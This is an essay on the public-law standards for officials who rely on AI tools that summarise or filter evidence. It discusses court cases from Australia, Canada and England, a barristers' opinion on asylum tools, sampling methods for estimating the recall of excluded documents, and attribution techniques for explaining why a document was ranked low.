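Two lower courts found for McQueen. The second reasoned that he was trying to persuade the Minister, and that a plea in his own handwriting might make a different impression from a civil servant's paraphrase. The High Court of Australia did not doubt this, but it saw no error of law in relying on the paraphrase and unanimously allowed the Minister's appeal. The statute did not prescribe the form in which the information had to reach the Minister. According to Boughey, a minister may still have to look at the original if the statute requires it, if the material cannot be summarised (as with some photographs), or if the summary contains a request to do so.

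The Minister had all 213 pages in front of him, and the submission gave page references for particular points, but he chose not to turn to them. The care-home regulator is in a worse position, with neither the nurse's letter nor a page reference to it.

### What the summary must contain and who bears an omission

These judgments let an official decide from a summary only if it is accurate, reports the evidence and the arguments, and includes everything the official is legally bound to consider. A bare recommendation like the one the dairy board received is not enough, nor would a relevance score be, because neither reports the evidence and the arguments.

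If the material omits something the official had to consider, the authority bears the risk. Nobody has to show that the clerk was careless or that the official could have known. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the Minister's ignorance did not save his decision. But the person affected bears the risk of every other omission, which covers a lot of evidence. An opinion that might well have changed the kava-kava decision could be left out without legal consequence because the law did not require the decision-maker to consider it.

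The legal category is therefore narrower than the category of material evidence. The nurse's letter probably falls within both. A statute that allows a regulator to close a home for unsafe staffing surely implies that she must consider direct evidence about who was on duty. The case for including a routine rota that slightly favours the home is weaker. If a clerk had left the letter out of his summary, the owner would have good grounds for challenging the revocation, and it is hard to see why replacing the clerk with software should put the authority in a better position.

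The law can also allow a decision to stand even if it fails the test of control. Under the Senior Courts Act 1981, judges in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. The hospital timesheets disproved the nurse's letter, so a court might well leave Doyle's order in place even though she did not control the decision.

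### Delegation and fettering

A different objection is that whoever selects the papers makes the decision. Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discussed it in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers. Where a statute names the person who must decide, that person may not escape responsibility by handing the decision to somebody else. English law makes an exception, known as the *Carltona* principle after a wartime case, which lets officials exercise many of a minister's powers in the minister's name. Sales warns against assuming that this exception extends to software, but he thinks the question may not matter much where AI only assists a person who is actively deciding.

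Sorting papers can nevertheless amount to deciding. *When Ministerial Decisions Must Be Made Personally* (Isdale, 2023) summarises *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), in which Australian officials screened requests for the Minister to intervene in individual cases. They closed those in which they saw no unique or exceptional circumstances, so he never received them. The High Court held that the officials had exceeded their power because they were in substance judging the public interest, which the Migration Act reserved for the Minister personally. On this reasoning, filtering becomes deciding when it applies the test that the statute gives to the official. The care-home system ranks documents by their similarity to a query, which is very different from the test for revoking a licence, so it probably isn't making the official's decision. A system instructed to withhold any complaint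 that was "not credible" might be making part of that decision.

An official who makes the decision herself can also act unlawfully if she follows a rule or somebody's advice so rigidly that she won't consider the individual case. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. Sales worries that officials may come to rely unthinkingly on an algorithm's result. He suggests that using an algorithm could be lawful where the official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data.

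The requirement about data is the difficult one for the care-home regulator, because she cannot show that she considered all the relevant data unless she knows something about what was excluded. But if the requirement is read literally, the Minister in *McQueen*, who read 28 pages, would also fail it. Sales was mainly discussing systems that produce an outcome or a forecast, and he may have meant only that the relevant data must reach the official in some adequate form. If so, the requirement is close to the older rule about summaries, and the regulator still needs some ground for believing that the selection was adequate.

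### The Canadian cases on Chinook

Canada's Federal Court has considered several challenges to Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that visa officers use. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant complained that artificial intelligence had decided his case. Justice Brown answered that an officer had decided it, with input that software had assembled. He said the court had to judge whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether the officer had used AI.

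The Federal Court heard fuller arguments in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara had run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic stopped it, and she wanted to study management in Canada and bring her son. An officer refused her application because she doubted that Mehrara would go home afterwards and could not see how the course followed from her career. According to the file notes, the officer had used "Chinook 3+". One module of this program displays an applicant's details, such as age and marital status, in columns. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal that officers can adapt. Officers can open the application itself while they work.

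Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook, a tool built to organise and summarise, made it more likely that the officer had not looked at everything. They asked Justice Battista to rule that the court's record was incomplete without the material Chinook had generated, and to drop, in every Chinook case, the legal presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence before her. He refused both requests and called the fettering argument speculative. That argument relied partly on an estimate of how many minutes the officer had spent on the file, which the government disputed and nobody had tested.

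The missing material did not trouble the judge. He reasoned that the officer's working notes were like sticky notes, and that her final reasons had replaced them. Chinook can also display "risk indicators", which are warnings based on patterns in past applications, but this file had none and the officer testified that she didn't know what they were. Otherwise, the spreadsheets only rearranged information from the department's main case system. Without the presumption that officers have considered all the evidence, they would have to itemise and analyse every piece of it in every case.

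Mehrara still won, because her study plan explained in detail why she needed the course and the officer doubted its logic without giving reasons for preferring her own view. The Federal Court set the refusals aside and sent the applications to a different officer.

Her success is a good argument for the court's approach. An applicant knows what she submitted and can compare it with the reasons to see what the officer failed to address. Justice Battista said that this should not be an onerous task where the evidence is important. This applicant didn't have to find out whether the officer skipped her plan, the spreadsheet didn't display it, or the officer read it and misunderstood. Her lawyers had also filed a 1,105-page affidavit, including exhibits, about Chinook and related technology, but she would have won without it. The approach also treats people and software alike, since judges don't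 ordinarily demand a clerk's rough notes. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the case from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, links the approach to the general rule that officials' internal deliberations stay private unless there is some reason to suspect that they were unlawful.

### Errors that the person affected cannot see

Comparing the file with the reasons works well when the challenger wrote the file, as Mehrara did. But the regulator's file on the care home includes inspectors' notes, complaints from families and letters from people the owner has never met. The nurse wrote directly to the authority, and if the owner doesn't know about her letter, he can't tell that the reasons omit it. The nurse knows about the letter, but she doesn't hold the licence and may never see the reasons. A sensible owner would ask his night staff for statements, which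 would often solve the problem, but not if the letter came from a resident's daughter who happened to visit on one of the eleven nights.

Justice Battista also said that the presence or absence of an analysis in the reasons is enough to establish whether the decision-maker considered the evidence. He is right about absence, but *McQueen* gives reason to doubt that the presence of an analysis is enough. The Minister's reasons stated that he had considered McQueen's documents, but the Australian courts found that he had not read them. The lower courts based that finding on evidence of how the decision was made: the photograph, the hours available and the unmarked pages. Without that evidence, the reasons would have looked like proof that he had read the file. The reasons discussed the representations because the department had written both the summary and the reasons. If one language model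 summarises a file and then drafts the decision, the summary and the decision will likewise agree, and their agreement will be little evidence of what the official thought.

Evidence of that sort may not survive. Every day, Canada's immigration department deletes everything that Chinook generates. Lawyers usually seek missing documents by applying for an order to produce them, but Mehrara's lawyers did not apply because there was nothing left to produce. Justice Battista replied that if such an application fails, the court can still consider the documents' absence when it asks whether the authority has justified its decision. He warned that the daily deletion might not be best practice.

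The judge in *Mehrara* also limited his ruling to the error in this case, the reasons for this decision and the evidence about how Chinook currently works. He found that Chinook, at least in its present version, neither brings in outside information nor reworks the evidence. Administrative Law Matters doubts that it counts as artificial intelligence. The care-home system, by contrast, rewrites evidence when it summarises and withholds nine-tenths of the file, so a judge could accept everything in *Mehrara* and still want to know how that system made its selection. For now, though, the commentary advises sceptics of these tools to focus on access-to-information requests and changes to the statutes, because a court will probably not make the government explain the tools.

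Sales would have the English courts go further. In judicial review, the procedure for challenging a public decision, courts usually rely on the authority's duty of candour, its duty to volunteer the relevant facts, even unhelpful ones, rather than ordering it to hand over documents. Sales would apply this duty before a claim begins if an automated system made the decision, since claimants need information to show that they have an arguable case. He would also have judges extend the three-month limit for claims more readily. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he suggests requiring the authority to explain how the system works, because it holds the information. Courts already draw conclusions against a party who could call a witness on some point but doesn't.

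These proposals come from a lecture and do not bind courts. The last also depends on signs of a systemic fault, which usually appear only after a number of people have complained, so it would help later challengers more than the first. A simpler trigger seems fair for selections of evidence. If a claimant shows that software kept part of the file from the official, the authority should have to say how large a part and on what basis, because it can find that out quite easily and the claimant can't.

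### Counsel's opinion on the asylum tools

The most developed public-law argument against tools of this kind is *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint opinion that the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote in February 2026. The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned it to help people challenge the government, and the barristers worked from public information. The opinion is legal advice and does not bind courts. It covers the Home Office's two asylum tools, one of which summarises applicants' interviews while the other searches and summarises information about their countries.

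The barristers begin with the duty of inquiry, usually called the *Tameside* duty after a 1970s case. Decision-makers must take reasonable steps to get the information they need. The barristers argue that the Home Office must therefore assess how often the tools are inaccurate, whether they make decisions worse, whether they treat some groups unfairly, and whether something simpler would save as much time. It must then keep monitoring the tools. This duty applies when the department adopts a tool, before any caseworker opens a file, so it gives some legal force to the testing that Green and Cutts want.

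The duty to inquire is weaker than it sounds, because a public body normally decides for itself how much to investigate, and a court steps in only if no reasonable body could have considered its inquiries sufficient. The Home Office did run a pilot, although the barristers find it unclear how the pilot measured accuracy. They argue that courts should examine asylum decisions much more strictly than usual because these affect the most basic rights. That argument would not justify the same scrutiny of decisions about market stall licences.

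The caseworker must also consider all material evidence. The Open Rights Group opinion holds that it is not enough for an AI tool to have taken something into account if the caseworker has not. The barristers see no problem if she reads the whole interview and uses the summary as an aid, but her decision is legally at risk if she relies on a summary that omits something relevant. They suspect that caseworkers do rely on the summaries, because the tool would save little time if they also read everything.

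That suspicion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The barristers quote a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request that refers to a requirement for the decision-maker to review the full transcript, though they say they can find no clear guidance to that effect. A caseworker might also read a long transcript faster with a summary beside it, so some of the time saved may not come from skipped reading. Recording which pages caseworkers open could settle the question, and the barristers include an audit trail among their recommended safeguards.

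Two differences help reconcile their argument with *McQueen*, where the Minister lawfully read a summary and no originals. First, the Australian statute gave the Minister a very broad power with few compulsory considerations, whereas English courts expect the reasons in an asylum case to show that the official weighed every factor that might help the applicant. Second, McQueen's Minister relied on departmental staff who had gone through the originals. In an asylum case, that work is the caseworker's own job. If she relies on a machine's summary of the interview, nobody may have weighed the whole transcript for the purpose of the decision.

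The third argument concerns mistakes of fact. Courts mostly leave the facts to officials, but under *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004) a mistake can make a decision unlawful if it meets four conditions. The mistake must be about an existing fact, which can include whether evidence on some point is available. The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The person affected and their advisers must not have caused the mistake. The mistake must have played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning.

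The care-home case fits this well. A mistake about whether the nurse was on duty would fail the second condition, because that fact is contested. But if the regulator writes that no member of staff has come forward to contradict the allegation, the mistake is about whether evidence exists, and anyone can verify it by producing the letter. If the owner did not cause the mistake and the regulator relied on it, he has a case without having to prove that the nurse was telling the truth, though he must first find out about the letter.

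In the Open Rights Group opinion, the barristers say that, on what they currently know, they do not think caseworkers are delegating their decisions or fettering their discretion, although this could change depending on how the tools work in practice. This concession carries some weight because a critic of the tools instructed the barristers. The opinion also argues that fairness and data protection law entitle applicants to know about the tools and see the summaries.

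### The analogy with a human assistant

When courts have to judge an AI selection, they will probably start from the cases about human assistants, since those are the cases they have. The comparison works in several respects. Clerks also leave things out, nobody can directly inspect a clerk's reasoning, and an official who trusts a bad summary has the same problem whether a person or software wrote it. The rule in *Peko-Wallsend* can carry over to software with little change because it concerns what reached the Minister rather than why something was missing.

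The differences matter more to whether it is reasonable to rely on the selection at all. An official can question a clerk. If the regulator asks whether any of the night staff wrote in, a clerk who opened the letter can say yes and fetch it. He might also tell her without being asked, because she would obviously want to know that a nurse had contradicted the main allegation. The care-home system has no feature that would alert her in this way. Software can offer a substitute for questioning a clerk, like Marsh's panel, and searching every scanned page for a name can work far better than relying on a clerk's memory, but the official has to think of the question.

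Clerks also have professional duties. The High Court of Australia relied on Lord Diplock's remark, in a British planning case, that the law treats a department's collective knowledge and expertise as the minister's own. Boughey points out that this assumes expert and impartial public servants, which isn't always the case. The royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering welfare payments, found that officials had helped it to continue by failing to give frank advice. Boughey also cites reviews that link such timidity to insecure jobs at the top of the public service. Career pressure doesn't affect software, but it may affect the person who writes the software's instructions. An instruction to collect the evidence "for" each allegation can slant a summary as badly as an ambitious deputy can. The software applied that instruction to every file, though a conscientious clerk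 might have objected to it.

Sales counts consistency among the benefits of automation, since nobody wants a decision to depend on an official's mood. For selecting evidence it is a mixed blessing. Suppose that a clerk misses one important handwritten letter in twenty, and that a second clerk, starting afresh, does the same. If their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same letter only once in 400 times:

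$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{400}$$

Running the same software twice on the same scan will usually miss the same letter both times. Two clerks with the same training and the same backlog will also tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure for the clerks is too favourable. A regular fault is easier to discover than an irregular one. The authority could have learned that its software could not cope with handwriting by testing it on fifty letters, but no test will identify the page that a clerk skipped to answer the phone.

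The older cases help least with the scale of software faults. A faulty setting affects every file in the authority for as long as it is in use, not just the files one careless clerk handles. Sales notes that the Administrative Court, which hears these claims in England and Wales, has no formal process for examining cases that share an algorithm as a group, and suggests using pilot cases or group litigation. If the nurse's letter undoes one revocation, the same fault may have affected every revocation since the authority installed the software, and Sales finds several cases in which judges treated disruption to the public as an additional reason for refusing relief. He suggests that courts may need to give an authority time to put things right, so that it does not have to scrap an expensive system that generally works. A fault that affects hundreds of decisions could therefore be harder to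 remedy in court than a clerk's mistake in one.

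## Measuring what the system left out

An authority's staff can estimate how much relevant evidence its software has excluded by reading a random sample of the excluded documents. They can do this before any lawsuit and without knowing why the system excluded anything. Lawyers have checked large searches this way for more than a decade, and the method supports a serious argument that a well-tested system needs no explanation.

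### Precision, recall and elusion

Let the shown set hold $N_1$ documents, of which $M_1$ are relevant, and let the excluded set hold $N_0$, of which $M_0$ are relevant. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{M_1}{N_1}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{M_1}{M_1 + M_0}, \qquad \text{elusion rate} = \frac{M_0}{N_0}$$

Precision is the share of the shown set that is relevant, and when it is low the official wastes time. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents in the file that reach her. The elusion rate is the share of the excluded set that is relevant. Suppose reviewers read the 1,000 documents in the care-home regulator's shown set and mark 300 as relevant. Precision is then 30 per cent, but recall and the elusion rate depend on $M_0$, which nobody knows yet.

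Relevance judgements from the shown set alone cannot give a guaranteed estimate of $M_0$, even if the last hundred documents on the regulator's list are all junk. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Suppose two files have the same documents and scores, but the excluded documents are all irrelevant in one file and all relevant in the other. A method that uses relevance judgements only from the shown set gets the same data from both files, so it must give the same answer for both. To be safe for the second file, that answer has to allow for 9,000 missed documents. Somebody has to read part of the excluded set to justify a lower figure.

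A system can also have a low elusion rate and poor recall. If the shown set held only 30 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 1 per cent would still mean that the system had missed about 90. Recall would then be 25 per cent, yet the supplier could truthfully advertise that 99 per cent of what its system excludes is irrelevant.

### Drawing and reading the sample

The authority should start by writing down what counts as relevant. For the care home, this might be any document that bears on who was on duty or whether residents got their medication on the eleven nights. The definition should include documents that help either side, because the system's query was written from the allegation and may have missed evidence against it. Before anyone sees the results, the authority should also set the sample size and the result that would make it reopen the selection.

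Next, somebody lists the whole excluded set, including the duplicates that the software removed and the scans that yielded no text, and uses a random number generator to pick 600 documents from it. The readers must not know the system's scores. Mixing in some documents from the shown set helps to keep them from assuming that every document was excluded. They should read the scanned images, not the extracted text. A senior reader should then check each document marked as relevant. Relevant documents are so rare here that a few mistakes can distort the result. Readers who wrongly marked 1 per cent of irrelevant documents as relevant would find about six in 600 even if the system had missed nothing. At five minutes a document, the sample takes 50 hours.

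Suppose that the readers find six relevant documents and the senior reader confirms them all. The estimated elusion rate is $6/600 = 1\%$, so the system missed about $0.01 \times 9{,}000 = 90$ documents, and

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{300}{300 + 90} \approx 77\%$$

Another random sample of 600 documents might have contained three relevant ones, or ten. The standard exact method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the elusion rate of roughly 0.4 to 2.2 per cent. At those rates, the system would have missed between about 33 and 195 relevant documents, and its recall would be between about 61 and 90 per cent.

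If the readers had found nothing, the estimate would be no missed documents and perfect recall. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can give this misleading impression. When a share $p$ of the excluded set is relevant, the chance of drawing 600 irrelevant documents is about $(1-p)^{600}$. This falls to 5 per cent at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/600} \approx 0.5\%$$

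and 0.5 per cent of 9,000 is about 45 documents. (Allowing for the fact that nobody draws the same document twice brings this down to 43.) With no relevant documents in the sample, the authority could therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that recall was at least 87 per cent, but it could not claim that nothing was missing.

If the result is worse than the limit it set, the authority can lower the cut-off, rewrite the query or replace the text recognition. It then needs a fresh sample to test the change, because a system adjusted to catch the first six finds will catch them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make every guarantee they derive conditional on keeping the test sample separate from the one used to adjust the system.

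### How courts came to accept sampling

American courts first approved this kind of check in a discrimination case. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its subsidiary MSL over pay and promotion, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' markings, but they disagreed about how to use it. MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck (2012) refused to accept a fixed cutoff before anyone knew what it would exclude. He approved a plan in which senior lawyers trained the software, checked it over seven rounds, and then read a random sample of 2,399 documents it had discarded. The women's lawyers would see every document MSL's lawyers had read in the process, except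 privileged ones.

Peck wrote that he might care less about the science inside the supplier's "black box" than about whether it achieved reasonably high recall and precision. A 1985 study he cited gave good reason to distrust the familiar alternatives. Experienced lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident and believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones, but they had found only about 20 per cent.

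A standard formula gives 2,399 as the sample size needed to measure a percentage to within two points either way, with 95 per cent confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how lawyers then became oddly fixated on the number. But the two-point margin applies to the elusion rate, not to recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that sellers and commentators quote sample sizes in a way that makes estimates of recall look far more precise than they are. In the care-home sample, the interval is less than two points wide for the elusion rate but 29 points wide for recall.

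The women also complained that MSL had not said how many relevant documents the final sample of discarded documents could contain before the search would count as a failure. Peck thought the complaint was premature. He wrote that one "hot" document might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing might not matter. He was right that the documents' importance matters as well as their number. But if no limit is set in advance, the side that ran the search can later argue that whatever turned up was acceptable.

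An English court followed when Matthews (2016) approved the software for 3.1 million files in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, a claim about payments that company directors had allegedly made in breach of their duties. Reading all the files would have cost several million pounds, while the software was estimated to cost about £182,000 to £469,000, plus hosting. The process he described is close to the one above. Reviewers read samples blind, a senior reviewer rules on each disagreement with the software, and the rounds continue until disagreements fall to an agreed level. People have to check by hand any documents with little or no text. That rule would catch a page scanned upside down, though perhaps not the nurse's letter, which yielded plenty of text, some of it garbled.

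Matthews also relied on the parties' agreement and on the sixteen months left before trial, which gave them time to try something else. The Irish High Court had approved predictive coding a year earlier over one side's objection, provided the process was transparent enough. HSF Kramer's *Use of predictive coding for e-disclosure endorsed by English High Court* (2016) notes that a judge in New York was already calling acceptance of the technique "black letter law".

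An official can use the same method but can less easily rely on the courts' approval of it. Litigants owe each other a reasonable search at a proportionate cost, and Peck said that no lawyer with three million emails could honestly certify that a search was complete. Each side also has lawyers with good reason to challenge the other's sample. Nobody challenges the regulator's sample on the care-home owner's behalf unless the regulator sends him the protocol.

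### Studies of review by language models

The software in those cases learned from thousands of marked documents. A language model can instead work from a written description of what is relevant. According to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026), no American authority has yet declared this method reasonable for deciding which documents to hand over.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a study by the law firm Redgrave. Two reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In *Results Are In*, Keeling, who co-wrote the study, calls the documents deliberately difficult. In one review, a language-model tool called aiR labelled every document using a lawyer's prompts. In the other, an older learning system ranked the documents and a team of contract lawyers decided which were relevant. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000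 documents blind and found 73 relevant.

The language model had found 64 of the 73 and the team 47. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, give the intervals:

| Review | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88% (78–94) | 29% (23–35) |
| Older system and contract lawyers | 64% (52–75) | 39% (30–48) |

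The first review took one lawyer 18 hours and the second took 24 people 1,123 hours, according to the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*.

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and object that the comparison is unfair, because the contract lawyers could reject documents the older system found, while nobody could reject those the language model found. Before any rejections, the older system's recall was 97 per cent and the model's was 88. When the lawyers' rejections were applied to both, recall was 64 per cent for the older system and 59.5 for the model. Cormack and Grossman are not disinterested, since they developed a competing method that did well in their analysis. The 97 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because the older system had passed 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to the lawyers. But their main objection is sound, and the original study doesn't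 show that language models search better than older software.

Sampling only the documents the software excluded can miss relevant ones that people rejected. Cameron reports that the team's own check of the documents it had set aside put recall at 100 per cent, when the true figure was 64. The older system had shown the lawyers about 71 of the 73 documents the expert identified as relevant, but they marked about 24 of those irrelevant. Those mistakes were then used to train the software, and the standard check could not detect them. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* had insisted five years earlier that recall must cover the whole effort, including the work people do. If a clerk removes some of the care-home documents before the regulator sees them, the excluded set should include those documents too.

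Researchers who gather every study on a question face a similar problem, and some now use language models to screen titles and abstracts. *SESR-Eval* (2025) had models grade studies on a scale, then moved the cut-off from lax to strict. The aim was recall above 0.95 with precision around 0.50. At the laxest cut-off, recall was 1.00 but precision was only 0.12. Precision reached 0.50 only at the strictest, where recall had fallen to 0.23. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code-writing models, used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for screening. An engineer who had not seen the model's decisions re-read a random 322 records and would have included 53 of them. The model had excluded two of those 53, or 3.8 per cent. That is a good result, but with so few records the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent, if this was a simple random sample.

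### The argument that testing can replace explanation

If sampling can show that a system finds nearly everything, an official arguably doesn't need reasons as well. The philosopher Alex John London made the best case for this view in 2019, writing about medicine. He argued that people expect experts to explain themselves because they have in mind fields such as structural engineering, where the causes are well understood. In medicine they often are not. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. They were right to prescribe both because experience had shown that the drugs helped.

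Plausible explanations have also harmed patients, as when surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. A doctor's judgement is often as opaque as a neural network, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be her actual reasons. London concludes that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models harms patients' health and sometimes kills them. He recommends that regulators limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed careful tests, compare it with the people who now do the work, and keep checking it in use.

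The argument applies quite well to evidence too. A list of keywords can be fully explained, but the searchers in the 1985 study who relied largely on keywords missed four-fifths of what they were looking for. An official who insisted on a method she could understand might miss far more letters than one who accepted an opaque ranking with 95 per cent recall. A sample from the care-home file is also better evidence than an average over old files, because it tests the system on the file the regulator has to decide on.

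### One decisive letter

The sample of 600 had a one-in-fifteen chance of including the nurse's letter. Recall gives every document equal weight, so a system would score 99.7 per cent if it left out only the letter, but 77 per cent if it left out 90 duplicate rotas.

A sample has to be large to rule out even a few missed documents. To be 95 per cent sure that the system had missed fewer than ten relevant documents, readers would have to go through about 2,330 of the 9,000 and find none. To be equally sure that it had missed none, they would have to read 8,550. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other way of choosing documents avoids this problem. To rule out $m$ missed documents, readers have to check a number that grows in proportion to $N_0/m$.

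London could reply that every good medical test fails some patients, and that doctors use it because the alternatives fail more. That is a sound reason for the regulator to use the system. But a doctor who knows that a scan misses one kind of tumour can order a second test for the patients at risk. The regulator could order a second check of handwritten letters if she knew that handwriting was causing the errors, but she can't learn that from a recall figure.

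### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose the file holds 40 relevant handwritten documents, of which ten are in the shown set and 30 are among the 90 the system missed. Recall is then 25 per cent for handwriting and $290/350$, or 83 per cent, for everything else. The overall figure of 77 per cent does not show this difference. If night staff and elderly relatives write most of the handwritten letters, the system is discarding most of what they say.

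The remedy is to sample each group separately. A general sample of 600 would include only about eight of the 120 handwritten items in the excluded set, too few for a useful estimate. Reading all 120, as Marsh did, is better. The readers could also record which side each document helps, in case most of the evidence the system misses counts against the allegation.

London would welcome this, since he wants developers to test systems on data as varied as the real cases. But somebody has to think of separating out handwritten documents first, because the average hides any group that nobody separates. The best guide to choosing groups is some idea of why the system loses documents, and the six finds are a start. If two of them are handwritten, when handwriting makes up little more than 1 per cent of the excluded set, the authority has a strong clue that handwriting is one reason.

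### Disagreement about what is relevant

Unlike deaths in a medical trial, relevance is a matter of judgement, and reviewers often disagree about it. In the Redgrave study, the contract lawyers rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert thought relevant, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of those the lawyers thought relevant. They agreed on less than a third of the documents that at least one side called relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite similar or lower agreement between other pairs of professional reviewers. Even one archivist who judged the same records twice agreed with himself on only 60 to 81 per cent of those he had called relevant at least once.

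Peck had played down the problem in 2012, relying partly on earlier work by Grossman and Cormack that attributed most disagreement to human error and only 5 per cent to borderline questions. In 2026 they stress that reviewers can reasonably disagree about what is responsive. Cameron reports that the expert accepted ten documents as relevant and moved six to borderline after seeing the language model's reasoning on 151 he had rejected. The study does not show whether these changes corrected his errors or whether the model's reasoning merely persuaded him.

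In the care-home case, the owner's solicitors might say that the December rotas are relevant because they show how the home normally covered its nights. Suppose that, by this definition, the shown set holds 330 relevant documents and the sample of 600 contains 18. The elusion rate is then 3 per cent, the system missed about 270 documents, and recall is $330/600$, or 55 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the same software and sample under the earlier definition.

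Sampling cannot settle which figure is right, because whether the December rotas could properly affect the decision depends on the statute and the allegation. The official has to answer that question herself. She can ask the owner's solicitors to comment on her definition before the reading starts, as opposing litigants do. If they disagree, a second team can apply the solicitors' definition to the same documents, so that she can see whether the dispute changes the result enough to matter.

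## Explaining why an item was ranked low or excluded

The care-home regulator can learn, by sampling the excluded documents, that her system missed about 90 relevant ones. If the nurse's letter turns up among them, she will want to know why the system left it out. A useful explanation identifies which properties of the letter lowered its score, which documents ranked above it, and what change would have led to its inclusion. It must also let her judge whether those are proper grounds for keeping evidence from someone deciding about a licence. Software can help with everything except that judgement, which is a legal one.

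### A scorer that anyone can read

Suppose the authority instead uses a much simpler system that adds up points for each document and shows the regulator every document that scores at least 3.

| Property | Points | Nurse's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Names the incident | +2 | +2 |
| Falls within the dates of the allegation | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Is on official letterhead | +1 | 0 |
| Is handwritten | −1 | −1 |
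| Total | | 2.5 |

The letter scores 2.5, so the system excludes it. If the nurse had typed the same words, the letter would have scored 3.5 and reached the regulator. This sum fully explains the exclusion, and anyone can redo it. No other document displaced the letter, because the system uses a threshold.

The sum shows that the letter was marked down for being handwritten, which is an improper ground. Whether the nurse typed her letter has no bearing on who was on duty on the eleven nights. The regulator may give a handwritten letter less weight once she has read it, perhaps because she doubts who wrote it, but that is for her to decide. The penalty may have been added innocently by an engineer who knew that text recognition can garble handwriting and wanted to keep garbled pages off the screen. That would be a good reason to send handwritten pages to a person, but it doesn't justify marking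 them down.

The letterhead bonus needs the same scrutiny, because a handwritten letter on official letterhead would also have scored 3.5. Hospitals, councils and the home's own managers have letterhead, but night staff and residents' daughters mostly don't. A reviewer who looked only for penalties would miss this. A name can also mislead reviewers. If the engineer had labelled the penalty "low recognition confidence", the list would look purely technical but still exclude much the same letters. Somebody therefore has to read each line and check whose documents it affects.

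### Attributing an opaque score

The actual care-home system scored the letter 0.58 using an embedding model, which has no list of points to read. Analysts can still compute an attribution, an explanation of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Three common methods do this without looking inside the model, by changing the letter, scoring it again and recording the difference.

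A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the opaque one for texts similar to a single document. The software makes perhaps a few thousand copies of the letter, deletes random words from each, and has the ranker score them all. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, with one weight per word, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. A large positive weight on "tablets" means that copies containing the word tended to score higher. The best-known such method is LIME. Its weights describe the simple model, which can imitate the ranker poorly if the ranker reacts to combinations of words or to the broken sentences left by the deletions.

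Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features of the document are the players. The analyst starts with no features present, adds them one at a time, notes how much each one changes the score as it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. If $M$ is the set of $m$ features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ receives

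$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The shares add up to the difference between the score with every feature and the score with none. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, so in practice the software samples them. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) used up to 5,000 samples for each explanation.

A removal test is simpler. The analyst takes out one word, sentence or property, scores the document again and records the change.

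All three methods give the same results on the points system above, because each property adds its points regardless of the others. Their results can differ when properties interact. Suppose the scorer also gives a bonus of 2 to any document that both names a resident and states a time, and the letter does both. Removing either property loses the whole bonus, so a removal test credits each with 2, or 4 in total. The Shapley value credits the bonus to whichever property is added second. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1. A surrogate will usually credit each with between 1 and 2, and closer to 2 the more heavily it weights the copies nearest the original.

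None of these figures is a mistake. A removal test shows how the result would change if one factor were different, while Shapley values divide the credit for the result among the factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that this difference can matter to the person who receives the explanation. American lenders who refuse credit must state their "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed giving the factors with the largest Shapley values as the reasons.

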